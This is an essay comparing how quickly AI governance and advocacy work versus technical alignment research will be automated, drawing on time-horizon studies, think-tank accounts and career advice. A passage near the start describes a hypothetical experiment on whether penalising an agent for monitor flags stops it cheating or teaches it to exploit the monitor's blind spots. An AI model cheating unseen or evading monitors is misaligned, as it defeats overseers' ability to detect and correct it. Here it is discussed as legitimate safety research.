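# Whether Governance and Political Work Resist Automation Better Than Technical AI Safety Research

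## What governance work and technical research consist of, and what automation means

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether caused by misuse, accidents or systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Most people in the field do one of two kinds of work. Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Governance work shapes the rules and institutions that steer AI, and includes policy analysis, drafting, advocacy, coalition-building, official decisions and enforcement. AI systems now write code, run experiments and draft memos, so people choosing or funding careers in AI safety have reason to ask which work will take longest to automate.

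A common answer favours governance. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will soon do much of technical alignment research.
2. AI will take over governance work later.
3. Human effort is worth most where AI cannot replace it.
4. So people who want to reduce the risks from AI should shift toward governance.

Most of the dispute is over premise 2. People who expect AI to take over policy analysis and advocacy as fast as technical research reject it outright. The premise also depends on several factual questions: which occupations AI can speed up, what legislatures already use it for, how much lobbying depends on personal trust, and whether democratic legitimacy requires humans to do all of the work or only to make the final decision. Technical tasks within governance, such as testing models and writing standards, fit the premise poorly. Others object to both premises 1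 and 2 because each treats a whole field as uniform, when the ease of automation may vary by task.

Different people dispute premise 3. Those who want to use AI to speed up governance think a person may achieve the most by directing AI at work it does well. Work that still requires humans can also have little value if policymakers have no attention left for it or if rival lobbyists match every effort. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion in their own case, because a gifted engineer may be a poor lobbyist.

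### A bill and an experiment

A bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to hand each new model to an outside tester before release would involve several kinds of governance work. The first is analysis, in which someone at a think tank works out how many companies the rule would cover, what the tests would cost and whether they would have found anything in last year's models. Drafting turns the idea into text that a court can apply, which means defining "developer" and "largest", setting a penalty and checking the wording against existing law. Persuasion and coalition-building come next. The backers need a sponsor from each party, a trade association will drop its opposition if the bill exempts start-ups, and a union will endorse the bill if it protects whistleblowers. The authoritative decision comes when legislators vote and a governor signs the bill, which binds no one until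 then. Implementation and enforcement fall to an agency, which writes the detailed rules, approves testers, reads the first reports and decides whether to fine a company whose report seems inadequate. Real bills can also return to an earlier stage, as when the deal over start-ups requires the drafters to revise their definitions.

Many developers use a monitor, a second AI model that reads what an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own) is doing and flags anything suspicious. Suppose a researcher chooses to study whether penalising an agent in training whenever the monitor flags it makes the agent stop cheating or teaches it to cheat unseen. Designing the experiment means planning two copies of the agent, one trained with the penalty and one without, and a set of tasks with chances to cheat that the researcher can detect without relying on the monitor. Coding and running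 it means building those tasks, launching the training and restarting it when it crashes. If the flags fall by 90%, the result is still hard to interpret, because the agent may have become honest or found the monitor's blind spots, or a bug may have kept the flags out of the log. Finally, the researcher has to judge whether the agent is safe to release, which the drop in flags alone does not settle.

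The bill's outside tester has to run experiments much like this one, and the agency has to decide what result is good enough.

AI companies track their own work using similar research stages. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. In January, agents mostly wrote code, and by August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. However, OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and a decision about what to study takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, which weakens the evidence that agents do little planning. The company also states that people still set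 its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Automation, augmentation and three ways to resist

Automation means AI does a task with little or no human labour. Augmentation means AI makes a person faster or better at the task. Premise 1 could refer to either, and the conclusion depends on which, because automation removes the need for a researcher, whereas augmentation can make an hour of that researcher's time worth more.

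Much of the recorded use is still augmentation. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, and scientists followed up to question, check or revise the output after about a third of their requests. OpenAI's own researchers delegate far more, but they still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

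Highly automated research can also leave people with work to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about alignment research, distinguishes AI that matches top human experts at the research from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. AI could reach expert level well before hand-off, while people still read its work as it is produced and intervene when they see a problem. The people left in such a process tend to become its bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, which limits the pace of the whole process. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own researchers' effort.

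"Resisting automation" is also ambiguous. It can mean that AI cannot do a task, that AI is not allowed to do it, or that people will not accept AI doing it.

If no AI system can tell from a committee chair's tone that a promised vote on the bill is now in doubt, the bill's backers need a person in the room until the systems improve. A model might weigh the bill as sensibly as the median legislator, but the rules let only members vote, and better models don't change the rules. Lack of acceptance is a weaker barrier than lack of ability or formal rules. No law stops a legislator from meeting with an AI agent sent by an advocacy group, but the legislator may refuse. Such refusals can become less common as people get used to AI, without any formal decision, and they are possible only when people know that they are dealing with AI.

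Research has these barriers too. For example, a company can require a human to approve a model's release even if AI would make a better judgement. But most evidence on research automation concerns what AI can do, and tests of ability cannot show how long a legal rule or a social refusal to use AI will last.

### How far research automation has come

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, which in simple form is

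$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the formula gives one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

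METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best models' horizon was about an hour and doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

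The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an earlier analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI barely increases between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. All the progress since early 2025 has been in the harder range.

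The measure's omissions matter more for premise 1. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can score, and its human testers start without prior context, like a new hire. Real work depends on earlier conversations and on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully state. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of by automatic test. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. These tasks resemble the first and last steps of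 the imaginary experiment, in which the researcher picks a question and later decides what the answer is worth. Models are improving on such hard-to-score work too, as Kinniment and colleagues also report, but from a lower level.

Figures from working laboratories look more modest than METR's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that, by OpenAI's count, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. The 46% roughly suggests a horizon of a few hours for unaided work on OpenAI's own tasks, compared with 27 hours on METR's cleaner ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) requires 80% reliability and finds a wider gap. Horizons inferred from models' general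 capability scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam considers the objections that part of this gap may come from converting scores into horizons, and that part may come from real tasks that nobody could have done. Even so, a researcher who needs dependable help will get less than the headline horizon suggests.

A second METR study looked at results instead of tasks. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely in large part because AI was helping with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds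 that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

If the doubling is real, the help that each researcher gets must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out; she is at METR but took no part in the study. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power. If the growth of computing power stays as it was, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour and from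 computing power spent on experiments. Suppose the two count equally, so that progress follows the square root of their product:

$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment computing}}$$

Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the study as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but says a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

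All of this concerns research that makes models more capable, whereas premise 1 is about research that makes them safe. The two share much of their work. The coding and running stages of the imaginary experiment would be much the same in either, and the premise is already largely true of those stages. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. Determining whether an agent has become honest or only learned to hide its dishonesty is a fuzzy task, one with no clear test of success. The time horizons are even weaker evidence about premise 2, because METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. A 27-hour horizon on those tasks doesn't directly measure how well a model would draft the bill or find it a second sponsor.

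## The case that governance work will stay human longer

People who expect governance work to stay human longer think that reaching agreement will remain slow even as research speeds up. A bill's backers, for example, have to get a particular legislator to agree before it has a second sponsor. Segerie (2026) states this view most clearly, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He expects AI to speed up technical safety work and even some inputs to governance, such as ideas and forecasts. But he calls consensus "a human process" that AI won't speed up by default, so he expects human coordination to hold up progress more and more as research gets faster.

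### Agreement as the bottleneck

Suppose a safety measure needs $R$ years of research and then $P$ years of politics before it binds anyone, and AI speeds up the research by a factor $a$ and the politics by a factor $b$. The total delay is

$$T = \frac{R}{a} + \frac{P}{b}$$

If the research takes two years and the politics three without AI, $T$ is five years. If AI makes the research ten times faster but doesn't speed up the politics, $T$ falls to 3.2 years. Doubling the speed of research again would then save about five weeks, whereas doubling the speed of politics would save a year and a half. These numbers are invented, and in practice the two stages overlap. Good research can also shorten the politics. Segerie himself shows policymakers an experiment on misbehaving AI agents in all his presentations, because he thinks nothing else demonstrates the danger as well.

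Segerie thinks politics is already the slower step. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices, gives its top score of 35% to Anthropic, while a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would reach 59%. This is decent evidence that companies leave known measures unused. Segerie, who meets many policymakers, also guesses that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential ones have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. A similar bottleneck can arise inside companies. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* points out that some safety methods need scarce computing power, and therefore management's support, more than they need extra thinking.

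Segerie wants people to move specifically into the advocacy side of governance, and many of those he would move already work in governance, writing policy papers. By the count he cites, AI governance in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He would like a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates per researcher.

### Five grounds for expecting people to keep the work

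Legal authority is the simplest reason to expect governance work to stay human longer, since only legislators can vote on the testing bill. Officials also have discretion over how to enforce a law once it passes. Segerie notes that regulators have barely enforced the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and he fears the same for the EU's AI Act. However, legal authority directly protects only the jobs of people who hold office. It keeps an advocate's job human only if office-holders insist on dealing with other humans.

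People might insist that humans do governance work because they want accountability. Voters want someone they can question, blame and remove. In *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, expects people to want government decisions to come from real people. He adds that the law often requires a person to bear responsibility, as it does with chartered engineers. If an agency fines an AI developer, its director will also have to defend the fine in court and will want an analyst who can testify about how the agency decided on it. Theorists of democratic legitimacy disagree about how much of the underlying work people must do themselves.

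Deals also depend on trust between people who meet. When Anthropic's Mythos model made politicians more aware of AI's hacking abilities, officials still asked Segerie whether it was "just hype". He says he had to be the trusted person in the room who could concede that Anthropic is good at marketing and still insist that the trend was real. The officials could have read this in many reports, but they wanted to hear it from someone whose motives they could judge. Segerie also thinks policymakers rarely change their minds until several people have independently told them the same thing, and a thousand messages from one AI model would hardly count as independent.

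His evidence on persuasion could just as easily favour automation. He cites research by the political scientists Broockman and Kalla on deep canvassing, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If persuasion is that weak, it takes a great many conversations, which is good for human employment if only humans can hold them. But AI can repeat a conversation far more cheaply than a person can.

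It is also hard to train AI to do political strategy. Todd explains that developers train a model by letting it attempt a task, grading the result and adjusting the model to make good results more likely. That suits mathematics and coding, where grading is automatic. A campaign for the testing bill produces one result after perhaps three years, and nobody can say whether the union's endorsement or a well-timed scandal decided it. Nobody has records of every step in thousands of similar campaigns, either. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task, and political strategy does badly on all of them: how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many domains the task combines.

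Yet this argument justifies expecting little more than a delay. Todd wrote when time horizons were far shorter, and even then he allowed that models might soon surpass most people at messy, long-running work. The difficulty also applies to research, because deciding which alignment problems matter gives feedback about as slow and ambiguous as a campaign does. Africa expects that kind of judgement to be the last part of alignment research that AI takes over.

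Finally, AI companies earn little by automating their own regulation. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated*, a ranking based on one person's judgement and posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives two points out of five to the economic incentive for automating a field that includes threat modelling, forecasting and tracking of computing hardware. It makes an exception for companies that automate the work to control the rules.

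This argument is also the weakest. Law firms will pay for models that can draft contracts, and drafting a statute takes much the same skill, so general-purpose models can get better at regulatory work even if no company is trying to make that happen.

### If AI outperformed people at every task

A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, classifies the jobs that might remain for people even if AI outperformed them at all cognitive and physical labour. It assumes that this AI has already spread through a rich economy such as the United States.

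The taxonomy puts DC lobbyists among face-to-face roles, alongside nannies, sports coaches and hospice caregivers. To replace them, a robot would have to cost less than the person and overcome the distrust people feel when they know they are dealing with a machine. The taxonomy puts legislators, judges, financial regulators and other government officials in a separate group of roles, where people refuse to hand over major or final decisions however well AI performs.

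The paper forecasts that the refusal will be strong at first and then weaken slowly as AI systems prove reliable and people get used to them. Adoption would be much slower than in the rest of the labour market. Society would permanently reserve some of these roles for humans, by law or by social pressure, and many people would still hold such jobs at the end of the process.

The authors call all this a light thought exercise and offer no data for it. Their placement of lobbyists is also questionable. They expect AI to match the best humans at personal services delivered online, such as consulting, and to leave only a few excellent people in demand. Lobbying done through email, video calls and written submissions looks more like those services than like hospice care.

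Under the same assumption, two of the five grounds no longer apply, and the other three apply only conditionally. Slow feedback no longer matters, because an AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task is by definition better at political strategy, however its developers trained it. The weak incentive to automate regulation no longer matters either, since nobody would need to train the system specially for policy work. Legal authority remains a barrier until legislators change the law. Accountability and personal trust remain barriers as long as people prefer a human even when the human does the job worse.

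People can give up a preference for humans when the alternative is much cheaper or faster. Todd gives the example of weddings, where most couples would prefer a live classical musician but use a recording because it costs so much less. A legislator who would rather have a human adviser may likewise settle for an AI briefing that arrives in a minute. A human lobbyist could also still attend the meeting while AI chose the target, planned the offer and wrote the talking points. With AI that capable, the argument supports expecting job security for people who make decisions and those they insist on meeting, but little for people who analyse policy or draft bills.

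### What career advisers conclude

Todd's 2025 article lists "getting things done in government" among the skills that AI will make more valuable. He means knowing whom to approach and how to frame a proposal so that it passes, and he recommends learning this by working for someone who is good at it, for example as a congressional staffer. He also guesses that civil service jobs in research briefs, advice and administration will shrink, while senior and political posts may grow. That would make his advice harder to follow, because most people reach senior posts through junior ones. So Todd recommends the standard routes only to people who think they can get past entry-level and routine analysis work.

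By May 2026 he was more worried about the speed of research automation. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, he cited a forecast by Anthropic's Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI research and development is automated by the end of 2028. He also described a huge need for people in policy and government, because AI raises problems well beyond alignment, such as concentration of power, and because companies probably won't pause dangerous development without political pressure. He did not infer this need from the speed of research automation.

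Qureshi then asked Todd on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether safety research and engineering weren't exactly the jobs that AI would automate first. Todd replied that the work left to people becomes more valuable as AI does the rest, probably until AI can do nearly everything, and that researchers who leave early miss the period when they matter most. He therefore accepts something close to premises 1 and 2 but still doesn't tell researchers to leave.

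Others favour governance for reasons unrelated to automation. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* argues that alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders lack access to the best models, and that companies racing each other may ignore the safeguards researchers find. Segerie cites a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders in which advocacy, policy and governance were the top priorities, but the ranking doesn't show how many of them had automation in mind. Segerie himself brings up automation at the end of his essay, as a reason to expect his main argument to become truer with time.

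Accepting premise 1 can also lead to very different conclusions. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes people who reason that if AI will dominate alignment research, humans should work now on getting safe and useful research out of future systems. Africa, who expects near-full automation of well-specified technical work by early 2027, wants funders to back senior researchers with good judgement.

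### Predictions that evidence could check

If the position is right, employment among political staff, lobbyists and advocates should hold steady or grow while hiring for technical safety research shrinks. The number of legislators can't test this because the law fixes it. Junior research jobs should disappear first, and Africa already recommends against hiring mainly for technical execution. A fall in research hiring wouldn't be conclusive, since funders can change their priorities for reasons other than automation. Research hiring might also rise for a while if partial automation makes each researcher more valuable, and that wouldn't refute the claim that governance work will stay human longer.

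Comparing jobs within governance avoids some of these problems. Todd's guess implies that jobs writing research briefs will decline relative to senior and political ones. If both kinds declined together, personal trust and accountability would be protecting senior and political jobs less than supporters think.

The position also implies that the gap between finding a safety measure and requiring it will widen. Segerie's example is DNA order screening, a fairly cheap precaution against engineered pathogens that experts have long advocated and the United States has still not made mandatory. However, his count of members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control points the other way. It has reached 40, doubling roughly every five and a half months since early 2023, which is not far behind the pace of AI itself. He replies that talk is only the start, and counts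 about three members who champion safety even when it hurts them. If that smaller number began to double as quickly, agreement would be less of a bottleneck than he believes.

The forecast that resistance to AI in governance will fade slowly can also be tested. If it is right, offices that make binding decisions will adopt AI for them years after businesses adopt it for comparable decisions, and legislators will still refuse to meet AI agents even after coming to rely on AI briefings. If the refusals faded within a year or two of capable agents appearing, accountability and trust would give governance workers little extra time.

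## The case that policy analysis and advocacy will be automated just as fast

People who reject premise 2 point to the daily work of governance staff. An analyst studying the testing bill reads reports and old statutes, works out what they imply, and writes it up briefly enough that a congressional staffer will finish it. Language models could do a rough version of this before they could run an experiment or work alone on a large codebase.

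The analyst also needs no laboratory and little computing power. In Cotra's simple model of AI research, if labour and experiment computing count equally, ten times the labour with no extra computing speeds up technical research by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 times. A desk study whose only scarce input is labour would speed up ten times. Some policy research needs other scarce inputs, such as interviews with officials or an agency's unpublished data, but a lot of it draws only on public documents.

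The lack of a clear test of success in policy work may speed up the replacement of ordinary analysts, even if it delays excellent AI analysis. Todd and Africa both expect it to slow automation, but it also makes a mediocre brief easy to accept. Broken code crashes and someone has to fix it, whereas a brief with a misleading comparison on page 12 can go to a committee without anyone noticing. An employer who wants to replace an analyst only has to believe that the AI's briefs are about as good, and the analyst will struggle to prove otherwise.

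### How much of the field is research

The ratio of researchers to advocates that Segerie cites comes from a 2025 count by the head of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States. By his count, 78% of the staff work in research, the kind of job that AI threatens first.

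He went through organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted titles such as "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research and "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy, and divided managers' time according to what their staff did. He left out government employees, most professors, everyone in technical alignment and the ten people at his own group. He says he made snap judgements about whether people worked on AI governance. He is confident that applying the method perfectly would give a ratio between three and four.

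One weakness of the count is that it relies on job titles, which don't always match people's work. Some fellows mostly brief staffers, and advocates write many letters and talking points. To adjust for researchers who do advocacy, he assumes that every researcher does it for a tenth of their time and half as well as a professional, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was arguing for more spending on advocacy and most of the large AI safety funders had turned his group down. Still, about 73 of the 202 researchers would actually have to be advocates for the two groups to be equal in size. A larger weakness is that the count omits government staff, who make and enforce the binding decisions, so it can't show how exposed governance work is as a whole.

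### What think tanks report about their own work

Think tanks have started to discuss their own automation openly, as Baer (2026) does in *Mission over Model* for the Carnegie Endowment. In *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks*, staff at the Center for Global Development concede that language models can already make a passable attempt at a literature review or a policy brief. They report that think tanks have mostly used AI for small improvements, such as drafting a LinkedIn post, and have rarely handed over whole tasks. They list work that AI can't do, including judging political feasibility and building trust, but add that it remains human "for now".

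The institute has also published *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World*, but it has little bearing on who will write policy briefs. Despite its title, it is about public services, and its examples are AI tutors in Nigerian schools, software that catches clinicians' mistakes in Kenya and advice lines for farmers.

Erica Schoder, who runs the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, went further in a speech in Morocco in May, asking other think tanks whether one could exist without people (Schoder, 2026). She said that since late 2025 AI agents have been able to "ostensibly produce what we produce", meaning the outreach as well as the research and drafting. She still thinks the answer is no, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the documents.

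In *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?* (2026), Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, describes finishing a hundred-page study of rural broadband subsidies in two weeks, using AI assistants that cost a few hundred dollars. One set assembled the data, wrote the code, proposed statistical models and drafted text, and a second set re-estimated the results as a check. He says a project like that would once have taken him a year and several human assistants. This is one man's account of one project, and he drew on decades of experience to direct it, but AI still took over jobs that people would once have done.

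A survey of British think tanks found nothing so dramatic. Researchers at the University of the West of Scotland invited 554 policy analysts and researchers from 94 think tanks to take part, and interviewed eight people from that group at length. Their article came out in May 2026 and concluded that generative AI played a rather insignificant role in policy analysis. Analysts used it for menial tasks and for publicising finished work, while people still came up with the ideas and shaped the proposals. (The 554 are the people invited, which is a larger number than those who answered.)

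The data may be much older than the article. *Artificial intelligence and think tanks impact on policy analysis*, a conference paper from the same university, presented survey and interview results from UK think tanks in September 2024. It names Bard as an example of generative AI, though Google had dropped that name in February of that year. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the article uses the same survey. If so, it describes analysts who had early chatbots and no agents.

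But old data can't fully explain the low use. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, left a recent meeting of leaders in his field with the impression that most of them were not yet using AI deeply. In *One Nuclear Policy Thinker's Approach to AI Use* (2026), he describes his own use as broad and deep, although he doesn't let AI write his prose. If his impression is right, think tanks are adopting AI more slowly than AI companies are, which protects analysts for now, whatever the models can do. How long that protection lasts probably depends on funders, who may start to ask why one institute needs a year for a study that another finishes in two weeks.

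### Tests of AI on policy analysis

The cleanest comparison, and one of the oldest, is *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025). Two junior researchers at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects UK growth and productivity. They had similar experience and the same briefing, but only one could use AI tools, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

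| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The final reviews were similar in quality, although only four studies appeared in both reference lists. AI halved the combined time for analysis and synthesis, but the government departments that had commissioned the reviews thought the AI-assisted first draft was weaker, and it took longer to fix. Even if analysis and synthesis had taken no time, the researcher using AI would still have needed 57 hours for the rest of the work. Only one researcher worked on each review, so differences between the two people could explain part of the gap. The work was also done between January and March 2024, which is a long time ago for a test of AI.

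*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger pilot of three kinds of AI tool, which ran from October 2024 to April 2025. Researchers used the tools on 19 evidence products for the UK Foreign Office, most of them reviews that take six working days. The ten researchers recorded what they thought of the tools, and the team classified 34% of the comments as positive, 46% as mixed and 20% as negative. Comments on speed were 44% positive and 6% negative, while comments on quality were 22% positive and 28% negative. Nobody compared the finished reviews with ones written without AI, so these figures measure only the opinions of researchers who were judging tools that might replace them.

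Verdicts like these can become outdated quickly. Avis and colleagues recount that Haman and Školník tested ChatGPT on literature reviews in 2023, found that two thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and firmly advised against using it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it.

Results from benchmarks of how well models understand policy documents are mixed. The Stockholm Environment Institute built an AI reader that extracts summaries from evaluation reports, and its agreement with human coders was about 85% (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026, *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*). Whether that is good enough depends on how often human coders agree with each other. *PolicyLLM* (2026) presents a benchmark of US and Chinese policy and reports that general-purpose models often struggle with policy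 tasks. A system built from three specialised models did significantly better, which suggests that training can remove at least part of this weakness.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has built a system called Paperwright that picks a question within a given topic, finds data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and sends it to its own AI referees. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman (2026) recounts typing one sentence on the morning of a podcast recording in November, asking what Britain's minimum wage increase had done to jobs, incomes and poverty. He then taught a class and had lunch, and three hours later he had a 90-page paper. This process is close to automation in the strict sense. Length and speed don't show that the work is good, though, and Furman has posted five of the system's papers so that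 others can judge them.

People still have to choose how to use such systems. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge tested four ways of using language models on 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for preferring one method, and even the fully automated approach left people to interpret the results. This is a good reason to keep someone accountable for the analysis, but not to expect many jobs, because one official can choose the method for an entire archive.

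The evidence for advocacy is thinner. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* reports an experiment in which a language model answered audience questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the style of the politicians and other public figures on the panel. A representative sample of 948 Britons compared its answers with the real ones and rated the model's higher on all three measures. The panellists had been speaking live and could not edit their answers, which probably helped the model. An answer can also seem authentic without changing anyone's mind, and lobbyists usually need to persuade a few particular people who know whom they are talking to.

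A better test would have the eventual readers of policy advice judge it blind. Safaei and Longo (2024) came close in *The End of the Policy Analyst?* They gave retired senior public servants briefing notes written by AI, by people, and by AI with human editing, and told only one of two panels that AI was involved. The models they used are now so out of date that the study's design is more useful than its result. Repeating it with current agents would be cheap and would give more direct evidence about premise 2 than any time horizon does.

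### Whether a finished brief changes anything

Schoder's reason for keeping people involved is that documents alone don't persuade legislators. She said that in fourteen years she couldn't recall a brief changing a legislator's mind by itself. In the cases she could recall, a brief raised a question, which led to a conversation, which led to the change. If AI wrote a sound white paper overnight, she expects that nobody would act on it, because nobody had taken part in producing it. A trade association that spent a month arguing over the definition of "start-up" in the testing bill has much more reason to defend the result than it would an equally good definition that arrived by email.

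This is probably right about influence, but fewer jobs are safe than it suggests, because most analysts never had much influence. Schoder herself asked her audience who had read the 500-page report. The staff count's author thinks most AI governance research is too abstract to address any particular law, and that putting recommendations on a website is typically an ineffective way to reach policymakers. If he is right, AI can replace much of that research without being able to persuade anyone. It only has to produce papers that funders will accept, and it already does so at a small fraction of the cost.

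Schoder warns that funders see a think tank's papers but not the conversations around them, so a think tank that uses AI to publish more will look healthier while it loses the meetings that used to come with the writing. She wants think tanks to make those meetings visible and get funders to pay for them. Even if that works, the people who keep their jobs will be those who can run the meetings. The Center for Global Development also wants to hire more people like this, including networkers and "political fixers."

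Many of today's researchers could learn to do this, and some already do. Analysts whom committee staff call before a vote have little to fear from automated brief-writing, at least until the staff prefer to ask a model. But someone who leaves alignment research for an ordinary policy research job, hoping to stay ahead of automation, would be moving into work that Wallsten already gives to AI.

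## The case that the dividing line runs between tasks, not fields

Some people think it is a mistake to compare governance with technical research as whole fields, because both contain work that AI already does well and work that it may do badly for years. Governance work includes both checking that a testing bill uses the word "developer" consistently and guessing whether a union will keep supporting the bill once start-ups are exempt. In a technical experiment, an AI agent might write the training code overnight, but someone would still have to judge whether the trained agent had become honest. On this view, the consistency check has much more in common with writing the training code than with the guess about the union, and a person choosing a career learns little from the name of the field.

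### Why checkable work goes first

Training suits mathematics and coding, as Todd notes, because a computer can grade the results. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, extends this reasoning to all tasks and lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and checks can rank one decent solution above another. Sudoku has most of these properties, while a new diet has almost none. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it is healthy.

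Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, describes the same idea as how well AI can practise something, which requires being able to start over. The backers of the testing bill can't start over, because the legislators who turned them down last year remember doing so.

People can also make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a set of tests for a program, which take work to prepare but make every later check quick. An agency could do the same by listing everything a company's safety report must contain. A model could then find missing items in seconds, though the list wouldn't show whether the items in the report were true.

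*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI as taking over a task only if it can produce the output cheaply and a human can also afford to verify it. When feedback is slow, verification is expensive even if reading the work takes an afternoon, because the person who approves it stays responsible for the outcome for years. The paper's example is a venture capitalist, but a think tank director who signs a forecast of what the testing bill will do is in much the same position.

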